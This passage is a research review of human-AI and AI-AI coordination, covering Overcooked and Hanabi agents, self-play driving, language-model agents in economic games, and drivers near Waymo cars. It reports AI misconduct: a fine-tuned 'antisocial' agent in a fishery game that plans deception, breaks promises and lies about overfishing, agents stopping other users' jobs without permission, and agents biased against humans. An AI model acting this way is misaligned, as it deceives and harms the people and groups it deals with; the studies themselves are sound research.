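Another approach is to let the agent meet many conventions in training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this in two steps, under the name fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved every agent at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The result was a pool of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from the pool. The partners no longer learned anything, so the new agent had to adapt to them. (Carroll and colleagues had also tried a population, but its three members all trained together, which tends to make agents alike.)

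Including unskilled partners in the training pool, rather than only fully trained ones, more than doubled the new agent's deliveries with an imitator of human play, from 4.7 soups a game to 10.6. People stand still much of the time in this game and expert partners seldom do, so an agent trained only with experts has little experience of a cook who is in the way. Increasing the pool from 4 agents to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it further to 128 added almost nothing. In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and participants preferred it to the alternatives, including an agent trained with a human model.

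All 96 partners had learned from the same reward, however, and people's preferences don't always match it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. People also differ from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that 25 participants in the ring-shaped kitchen followed several conventions, so an agent had no single human convention to learn. More recent agents try to infer their partner's strategy, much as the planners update a belief about a driver. In a study of 119 people in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), such an agent scored higher with human partners than two agents trained on populations.

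### Varying the kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training an agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trained only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens that a program generated at random from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. This favors rules that still work in a new kitchen, such as "fetch an onion, and don't block the other cook", over rules tied to one layout, such as "go to the third square from the left".

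Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained with fictitious co-play, scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Eighty people then played in two kitchens with several agents, one of which had never seen either kitchen. Teams with this new agent scored higher than teams with a fictitious co-play agent trained in those kitchens. They scored lower than teams with an agent trained using E3T, a method that trains an agent in the test kitchen with a partner whose moves are partly random. Participants still rated the new agent above the E3T agent, and they bumped into it least. It tended to get out of the way, which people like, but the team delivers less soup this way when the person is playing badly.

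Varied surroundings don't always get rid of conventions, though. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a task much like a lever game with two levers, in which two agents earn a reward only if they meet at the same one of two places. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with new locations as long as their partner was familiar. With a new partner in new locations, they earned about half as much as an agent trained on both varied partners and varied locations. Varied surroundings had been enough in a similar small game used by Jha and colleagues, in which the players had to reach different squares. It isn't clear why the results differed.

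### Programs written by language models

By late 2026 the best results with unfamiliar machines came from programs written by language models. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models the rules of a game and asked them to write a program that would play well with strangers. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise its program, and could test it only by having it play with copies of itself. The finished program then played without any help from the model. The table shows average scores over the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which cooks don't see everything. The figures for the first three methods come from the designers of that version.

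| Method | With copies | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The older remedies hardly worked in this version, while the written programs scored almost as well with strangers as with copies of themselves. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. This ability is new, since an earlier attempt with GPT-5.2 had failed even in simple games. It also depends on the instructions. When the researchers instead asked for the highest score with copies, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers.

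Two runs of one language model share everything the model has learned, unlike two networks with random starting points. This may partly explain why the method works. Shared knowledge also helps people who lose each other in a city meet at an obvious landmark, and other-play rules out such help by design. Recall of the test seems a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new kitchens the researchers designed.

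In Hanabi, an agent's performance still depends heavily on which unfamiliar partner it plays with. Chirra and colleagues used as partners a set of bots trained on records of human games and a bot that follows the written conventions of human players. Off-belief learning, one of the strongest earlier methods, trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them.

| Agent | Copies | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
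|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning scores almost perfectly with agents trained the same way but does very poorly with the last bot. Reading the conventions raised Fable's score with that bot by more than five points, and the small drop with the other bots may be due to chance. The agent in the last row combines the two approaches. It is a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what the written program would do. It did best with both kinds of bot, but the tests did not include people.

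### Self-play on the road

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, found that self-play worked well for driving, although driving's many customs might suggest it would fail. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving experience an hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors. After training on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human driving data, the policy had the best results to date on three benchmarks, which *Pictura* (2026) lists as CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that it beat earlier systems in recorded scenes with human drivers and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

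*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that one advantage of self-play for driving is that the agents get into dangerous encounters that rarely occur in records of human traffic. But Gigaflow still relied on some human knowledge. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that its designers tuned nine reward terms and varied the training conditions to get natural, cautious driving. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

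Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. They trained one policy by self-play alone. For others, they first trained a network to imitate a small amount of human driving, then added a penalty to self-play for deviating from what that network would do. They tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes, both with copies of itself and among recorded human traffic.

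| Training | Collisions with copies | At-fault collisions among recorded people | Left the road among recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the combined failure rate fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. The test also used recorded drivers, who can't react. A car that relies on others to brake will hit them in such a test, but the test doesn't penalise odd behaviour that would alarm a real driver.

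*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes self-play policies prepared for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies handled junctions without collisions but fell short of Gigaflow's results. They disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as might be expected of policies trained only with copies of themselves. Other projects try to make simulated traffic more realistic. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards a car for driving as a large model of human drivers would. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving and their own rewards, whereas all road users in Gigaflow shared one steering model.

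### When conventions matter

An agent does not need a shared convention when facts that both sides can observe, often physical ones, leave only one sensible outcome. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 12 metres to stop even when braking hard, at 8 m/s², so if it is 10 metres from a junction, anyone waiting there has to let it pass, no matter who trained the agent driving it. An agent would learn this from either other-play or self-play.

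Driving on the left and driving on the right work equally well, and nothing physical distinguishes them, so two agents that chose separately would match half the time. The law settles which side to use, but only for an agent that has the law in its reward, its map or its training data. The Tartu cars that drove through stop signs had learned the physics of driving but not the rule that they must stop.

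Custom decides what physics and traffic rules leave open, such as who yields in a game of chicken like merging in slow traffic, or whether a flash of headlights means "go ahead" or "watch out". Such encounters may be a small part of driving. If physics and rules settle 98 encounters in 100 (an invented figure) and the other two have two equally good solutions each, separately trained cars will disagree about once in 100 encounters. In the lever game they disagree eight times in nine. This would explain how self-play can do well on driving benchmarks and terribly at Hanabi, where the meaning of a hint depends largely on agreement between players. Cars at low speed can also stop and try again, so a mismatch there will more often cause a delay than a crash.

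### One policy for people and machines

Some researchers now test each agent with both AI and human partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, tests agents with unfamiliar AI partners, programs that imitate people, and people playing in real time. Zhang and colleagues report the clearest positive result. They trained partners by self-play across many kitchens, saved each at an early, middle and late stage, and trained a new agent with all of them, again in many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's actions.

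In kitchens it had never seen, this agent had the highest average score with separately trained AI partners. It also did best with 73 people, who rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was an expert, but took it to another pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would get cooked. A single policy can therefore behave differently with different partners, without any input identifying the partner as a person or a machine.

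The driving results of Cornelisse and colleagues also suggest that training an agent to work with humans need not make it worse with other AI agents, since half an hour of human data reduced collisions with copies of the agent as well. Perhaps shared customs help machines for the same reason they help people. But the AI partners in both studies were easy to work with, because Zhang's came from the same training method as the agent and Cornelisse's were copies of it. Traffic will include cars from companies that trained them quite differently, and the Hanabi bots show that an agent can do well with one unfamiliar AI partner and badly with another.

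Zhang's agent also had only one partner at a time. When a robotaxi moves at a four-way stop, a person and another robotaxi may both see it, so it can't tailor the move to each of them. It has to find one action that works for both, and none of these experiments trained or tested an agent to do that.

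## How language-model agents treat people and other AI agents

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools such as email, a calendar or a payment account. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and is then trained to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Engineers choose a robotaxi's reward, simulator and training partners with traffic in mind, but a language-model agent gets no such preparation for the people and agents it meets. When it contacts a restaurant to move a booking, it may reach a member of staff or the restaurant's own agent, and nobody has programmed a response to either.

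A language-model agent's behaviour towards people and other AI agents comes from the text about people and machines it was first trained on, its later training and the wording of its instructions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, a survey of the field, add that the memory, tools and feedback around a model shape what it does. Researchers can test part of this by keeping a game the same and changing only the sentence that describes the other player.

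### A guessing game

In one well-known game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, which average 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. People most often guess between 22 and 33, so 0 usually loses against them.

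Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this game. Each model played 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. Their typical guess fell from 20 to 0, and the average drop was 15.6 points, a very large effect at 2.58 times the standard deviation across the models. Twelve dropped to 0, while others dropped less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 20 to 9. Adding "like you" lowered guesses by only about one more point on average. The other seven models were mostly older or smaller, and GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 against every opponent.

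Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware, in the limited sense of adjusting to opponents like themselves, and that they rank themselves as the most rational, other AIs next and humans last. Most of the result can be explained more simply, because decades of published experiments describe how people play this game, and a guess of about 20 is a sensible reply to human opponents.

The models' assumption about other AIs is less accurate. If all 28 played one another, each making its median guess against AI opponents, the average would be 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, and the twelve models that guessed 0 would lose. Zero would be the right guess against perfectly rational opponents, but the other models were not perfectly rational. The description of the opponents may have encouraged guesses of 0, as the paper gives it as "other AI models" in one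 place and "advanced AI models" in another.

### Playing against a copy

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to set out a serious argument for treating similar agents differently. If two agents tend to make the same choice, then when one cooperates, the other probably does too. Let *s* be the probability that they choose alike. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating yields 3*s* on average and defecting yields 5(1 − *s*) + *s*, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. The paper nevertheless reports that information about similarity can lead language-model agents to cooperate in games where they typically defect.

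In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) looked for such an effect in a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally between them. A player therefore gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but each player earns 16 points a round if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything.

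The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, identified by name. In the first two studies, the claim that a model was playing itself was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The researchers also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to put their own payoff first. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed, in points per round, when it was told it was playing itself rather than another AI agent. Each figure compares two sets of 100 games.

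| Model | Both told to favour the group: study 1 | Study 2 | Both told to favour themselves: study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

For the second study, Long and Teplica had another model rephrase the rules, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and stopped asking for reasons. Most of the effect disappeared, and several figures changed sign. Because they made all three changes at once, the study can't show which mattered most, but Sonnet 4 had clearly noticed the reminders. It counted them in its reasoning and, at the seventh, described them as putting more and more emphasis on competition.

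If the models had been applying the argument about copies, seeing their own name should have made them more generous under either instruction. In the first study, it made the group-minded models less generous. In a third study, which used four real copies of each model, a group-minded Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more when it saw its own name. None of the studies included a human opponent, so they don't show whether models treat people better or worse than they treat other AI agents.

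Wording unrelated to identity can matter just as much. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025), small open models playing another public goods game cooperated 65 per cent of the time under neutral instructions. They cooperated 93 per cent of the time when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89 per cent when told to maximise their own.

### A shared taste in prose

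Outside experiments, an agent may have only its counterpart's writing to indicate whether it is dealing with a person or a model. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films. Each pair was the same item described once by a person and once by a model, and the researchers didn't tell the five models who had written which description. When GPT-4 had written the model's description, the five models chose it far more often than people did for products, and somewhat more often for papers and films.

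| Item | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures are rough, because only six people judged each kind of item. Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that without labels the preference may have little to do with recognising an AI author. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts. That makes poor human writing a less likely explanation for the preference, but it does not show whether the models recognised AI authorship.

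Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the models' choices and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal and their own habits would predict. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure may be zero. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas models that were recognising their own kind might be expected to like their own prose best.

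Sellers who write their own advertisements lose customers because of this preference, whatever its cause. They can have a model rewrite the text, but then they are paying to reach buyers, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

### Training on descriptions of people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied the text about people that a model was trained on, but not its instructions. A language model wrote matching sets of news articles, policy briefs and forum threads about 1,625 ways in which people use AI assistants, such as surveying a field of research. In one set, people mostly use AI to help others, and in another they use it to exploit others, for example by leaving out contrary evidence to mislead funders. Two further sets describe people advancing their own careers honestly or just getting the task done. The researchers trained a separate copy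 of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 11 million words from each set. They call the copy trained on text about helpful users "prosocial" and the one trained on text about exploiters "antisocial".

The copies then played a trust game. The model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The table shows the average amount sent after the model had seen a record of ten earlier exchanges.

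| Who decides the return | Record | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial model acted warily toward people, especially AI users, but not toward devices. When it had no record of the recipient, it also sent less than the prosocial model to people and AI users, with a smaller difference for AI agents. In OLMo, a second open model, the antisocial version also sent less to an unfamiliar person than the prosocial version did ($1.10 versus $3.40). But the prosocial OLMo also sent more to an exploitative device, so the opposite result in Qwen may be specific to that model.

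These choices make little sense as strategy. The antisocial and prosocial models expected almost the same return, about $15, from sending the full $10 to an AI user with a generous record, yet the antisocial model sent less than half as much as the prosocial model. The prosocial model sent nothing to a person whose record showed three exploitative exchanges, but $4.30 to one whose record showed ten.

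The antisocial model seems to have learned the exploiters' outlook as well as a low opinion of people. It attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. It was also the most willing to help with malicious requests, although suspicion alone would have made it refuse more often.

### One bad fisher in five

Kumar and colleagues also tested groups in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully, so the group can keep fishing for all 12 months.

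Groups made up entirely of the original model did this in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one of the five agents with a prosocial one, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. With one antisocial agent instead, none of the 15 groups did, and the fish ran out after 3.7 months on average.

In the first month the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average, while the others took 10 each. That leaves about 37 tons, which grow to 73. The five can then take only about 7 tons each per month without shrinking the stock further. If they all return to 10 tons, they cannot fill their quotas in the third month. One large catch can therefore ruin the lake unless the others cut back quickly. Talking gave them no way to make the antisocial agent cut back.

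The antisocial agent also lied to the others. In every run, its private notes for the first month included a plan to mislead them, and it broke its promises to keep to a limit 82 per cent of the time. In one run, it chose a catch slightly over the agreed 10 tons because the excess would be easy to explain away, then told the others that the excess was an accident.

The researchers checked whether the documents had simply taught the model how a bad AI behaves. They removed descriptions of the assistants' own behaviour from the antisocial documents, and every group that included one agent trained on the edited text still failed. They also trained a copy of the model on text about misaligned AI, and 5 of the 15 groups that included it survived. What the model had read about people therefore had an effect of its own. When antisocial documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text, the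 model endorsed their claims about users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after ordinary web text.

Real training data is unlikely to be as one-sided as these documents, but companies publish reports on how people use and misuse AI, and later models may well train on those reports. The models were fairly small, and no people played in the games. Training on the documents also made the models prone to formatting errors, which the researchers only partly fixed.

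### Strategy, imitation or wording

A change in behaviour shows strategic adjustment if the agent changes its forecast of what the counterpart will do and then chooses a better reply to the new forecast. The guessing game results come closest to showing this, at least for human opponents. In the trust game, the agents' choices diverged from their forecasts, and in the public goods game much of the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the prompts.

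Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They divided 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. Each agent then chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, and the choice didn't affect its own payoff. Agents favoured members of their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when the researchers said that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Since the agents had no strategic reason to treat humans differently, the change must reflect something like a learned norm about people.

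Agents probably favour one another because they learned to imitate people. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024). Nearly all the models trained only to predict text favoured their own group, as people do, but only some of those with further training did. If imitation is the cause, developers can train much of the favouritism away.

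### One agent each, or one for everybody

Agents can also do badly together without any bias against each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user in a group, with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, in which researchers shared a computing budget, programmers queued to add code before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, or groups placed a joint order or booking. The users wanted different things, but reasonable compromises were available.

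The table gives results for two models when agents in a team could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient also got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
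| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator met individual users' requests about twice as often as the teams did. One such request was to pay a larger share so that others could pay less.

In runs with the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents interfered too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times a run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because someone had to decide which jobs mattered most, and agents that didn't interfere often failed to do so.

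Messages helped less than one might expect. In the joint bookings, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent's working text before it committed included the request in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

Ordinary organisational rules improved results in all three settings. In the computing task, teams of four and eight with a leader told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. At the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 71 to 95 per cent when it was told not to dismiss urgent patients, to use information relayed by someone else, and to book before ending the call. In the joint bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 then met the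 request in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without the block.

The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every request in one place, but users with rival interests might not trust a single agent to serve them all. The study had no teams of people for comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have managed the budget better.

### Should an agent treat another AI differently?

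An AI agent usually acts for someone. If a clinic's booking agent gives AI callers lower priority, it penalises the patients who sent them. The booking agent can't infer much about whose interests are at stake, or how urgent they are, from the fact that a caller is an AI.

Knowing whether a counterpart is a person or an AI can help an agent predict its behavior. A person may need more time to answer and may play differently against a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages and found that the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with an AI. But "AI" covers agents with very different models and instructions. Even two copies of one model may behave differently if one user wants to buy cheaply and another wants to sell at a high price, which weakens the case for cooperating with copies. A counterpart's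 record, its authority to make a deal and what it has agreed to do are usually better guides to its behavior.

Identity is also easy to fake. A single false sentence changed how much models contributed in the public goods game. Suppose copies of an agent cooperate with anyone who claims to be a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy earns 3 when the claim is true and 0 when an impostor defects. If the copies always defected, they would earn 1, so cooperating earns more on average as long as fewer than two thirds of the claims are false. But a successful impostor earns 5 where an honest copy earns 3, so other agents always have an incentive to pose as copies. A signature from the company that runs the agent could prove which model it uses, but not what its user has told it to do.

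The danger is greater if an agent's good treatment of someone depends on believing that they are human. Wang and colleagues report that bias against people can return when an agent is unsure whether its counterpart is human, and that an attacker can deliberately bring it back by tampering with the agent's stored beliefs. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) includes conditions that create this uncertainty by telling players that the group is mixed or that the others' identity is unknown. Agents on the open internet will often face the same uncertainty.

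An agent should be honest, keep its promises and respect other users' property, whether it thinks it is dealing with a person or a machine. Where a person would need extra care, such as in a medical emergency, it should assume that an unidentified party is a person or is acting for one. Being too considerate to a machine may waste a little time, but a patient mistaken for a machine could miss an appointment they urgently need. This assumption is less suitable when the agent is deciding whether to concede money or access, because anyone can claim to be a person in need. In those cases, the agent should check the facts that would justify the concession.

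## How people drive around automated vehicles

Drivers also behave differently around automated vehicles, often without meaning to. They may follow a robotaxi a little more closely than they would another car, or leave less room when pulling in ahead of it. The difference is usually a few metres or a fraction of a second. These changes matter because most simulations of mixed traffic assume that people will keep driving as they do now.

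### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo car

Waymo publishes sensor recordings that give the position of each vehicle near its cars ten times a second. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 25,906 nine-second scenes from these recordings. It reports 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers near it. In a cut-in, a human driver changes lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle. The first three rows of the table are medians at the moment the car cutting in entered the lane.

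| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car behind | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Share of gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Share of gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |

Drivers cutting in left two metres less space in front of Waymo cars than in front of other cars, although the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If you compared a random cut-in from each set, the Waymo car would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. The difference in speed doesn't explain the result, because when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins where the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.5 metres for Waymo cars and 9.3 metres for the others.

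By the worst-case rule described earlier, with the same assumptions, an automated car needs a gap of about 16 metres in a typical cut-in of this kind, twice what it gets. But the danger is less than that suggests, because a car that is faster than the one behind it pulls away. Alhuraish and colleagues instead take the larger speed advantage to mean that drivers close in on the AV faster. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, the gap was not shrinking when the driver entered the lane. The Waymo cars slowed by only 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

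The Waymo car's driving may also produce the smaller gaps. If it leaves a long space ahead, a driver can cut in near the back of that space to stay well clear of the car in front. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from a change in what drivers are willing to do. Their counts also don't show whether AVs attract more cut-ins, because each scene has one Waymo car and often many human drivers. On motorways the extra space may be small. The Federal Highway Administration's *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) estimates that AVs keep a time gap of 1.53 seconds and small human-driven vehicles 1.46, a difference of about two metres at 100 km/h.

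Some of the figures also look wrong. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres for Waymo cars, which is impossible if the gap at entry was 7.6 metres and both are distances between bumpers. The median lane change took 0.6 seconds, while other researchers using Waymo's recordings report averages of around four seconds. The two-metre difference therefore needs to be confirmed by an independent measurement of the gaps.

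### Lane changes in the same recordings

The other researchers, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), extracted 7,636 lane changes at speeds below 90 km/h for *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. They used software to sort the lane changes into two groups by features such as duration and sideways acceleration. Lane changes in the group they call cooperative took 4.6 seconds on average and gained the driver no speed, while those in the other group took 3.6 seconds and gained 5 km/h. They sorted the cars behind in the same way, and called a car cooperative if it belonged to the group that slowed down. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

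| Changing lanes | Behind | Lane changes | Lane changer cooperative | Car behind cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 5,397 | 57% | 25% |
| Person | Waymo car | 1,706 | 61% | 33% |
| Waymo car | Person | 533 | 69% | 32% |

People changed lanes slightly more gently ahead of a Waymo car than ahead of a human driver, and they slowed down more often when a Waymo car moved in ahead of them than when a human driver did. The second result is ambiguous, because a driver who slows down may be making room or may have been cut off. Chung and colleagues warn that the recordings contain errors, and they present the work more as a method than as a set of findings.

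The two studies are compatible, because a driver can enter the lane close to a Waymo car and still do it smoothly. That would fit the large share of gaps between 5 and 10 metres and the small share below 5. Chung and colleagues also fitted a model of how each driver chooses, in which people's choices looked less random when the other vehicle was a Waymo car. By their estimates, few lane changes had the payoffs of a game of chicken. This is consistent with treating a merge as chicken, because they looked only at lane changes already under way, when the drivers have largely settled who goes first.

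### A car disguised as automated

Recordings can't show how the same people would have treated the same car with an ordinary driver in it. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a road in the Netherlands with a non-automated Toyota Prius, driven by the same professional driver on every run. On some runs, the car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel.

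Eighteen men each drove ten runs in their own cars: one practice run, three with the Prius looking ordinary and six with it looking automated. In each run, the participant first waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand to mark the last moment at which he would still have pulled out ahead of it. He then followed it for about a kilometre at up to 60 km/h. The Prius then slowed down, which gave him a reason to overtake.

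Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps ahead of the Prius when it looked automated, and they left less room when they moved back in after overtaking it. Their following distance didn't change consistently, with about half staying farther behind the "automated" car and half staying closer. Soni and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a driver who pulls out ahead of another car relies on that car to react, while a driver who follows controls the distance.

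After the third run with the "automated" car, participants read a short text about it. Among those who read that it drove very safely and could predict what others would do, the average smallest acceptable gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or from 98 to 84 metres at 40 km/h. Those who read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings showed no clear change, and participants explained that a man was still at the wheel. The two groups already differed by two seconds before reading anything, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

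The test shows how a label can affect other drivers when the driving stays the same, but under favourable conditions. Participants lowered a hand, which carries no risk, instead of pulling out in front of the Prius. Most worked in science or engineering, and the researchers had shown them how to recognise the automated version. The result for following is also weak, because each satellite receiver could be wrong by 4 metres, equivalent to more than a quarter of a second at the speeds they drove.

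### Do people follow automated vehicles more closely?

In ordinary traffic, people seem to keep a shorter time headway behind AVs than behind human drivers. Wen and colleagues analysed Waymo recordings and found average headways of 2.23 seconds behind AVs and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers, a difference of about two metres at 50 km/h. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* reports shorter and less variable headways behind test cars from Lyft, a ride-hailing company. That study combined Lyft's recordings with an older set that contained no AVs, so some of the difference could come from the different roads and time period.

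There are three plausible explanations. People may trust a car they recognise as automated. They may respond to its smoother motion, whether or not they know it is automated. Or they may drive as usual, and the recordings may show AVs in different traffic conditions.

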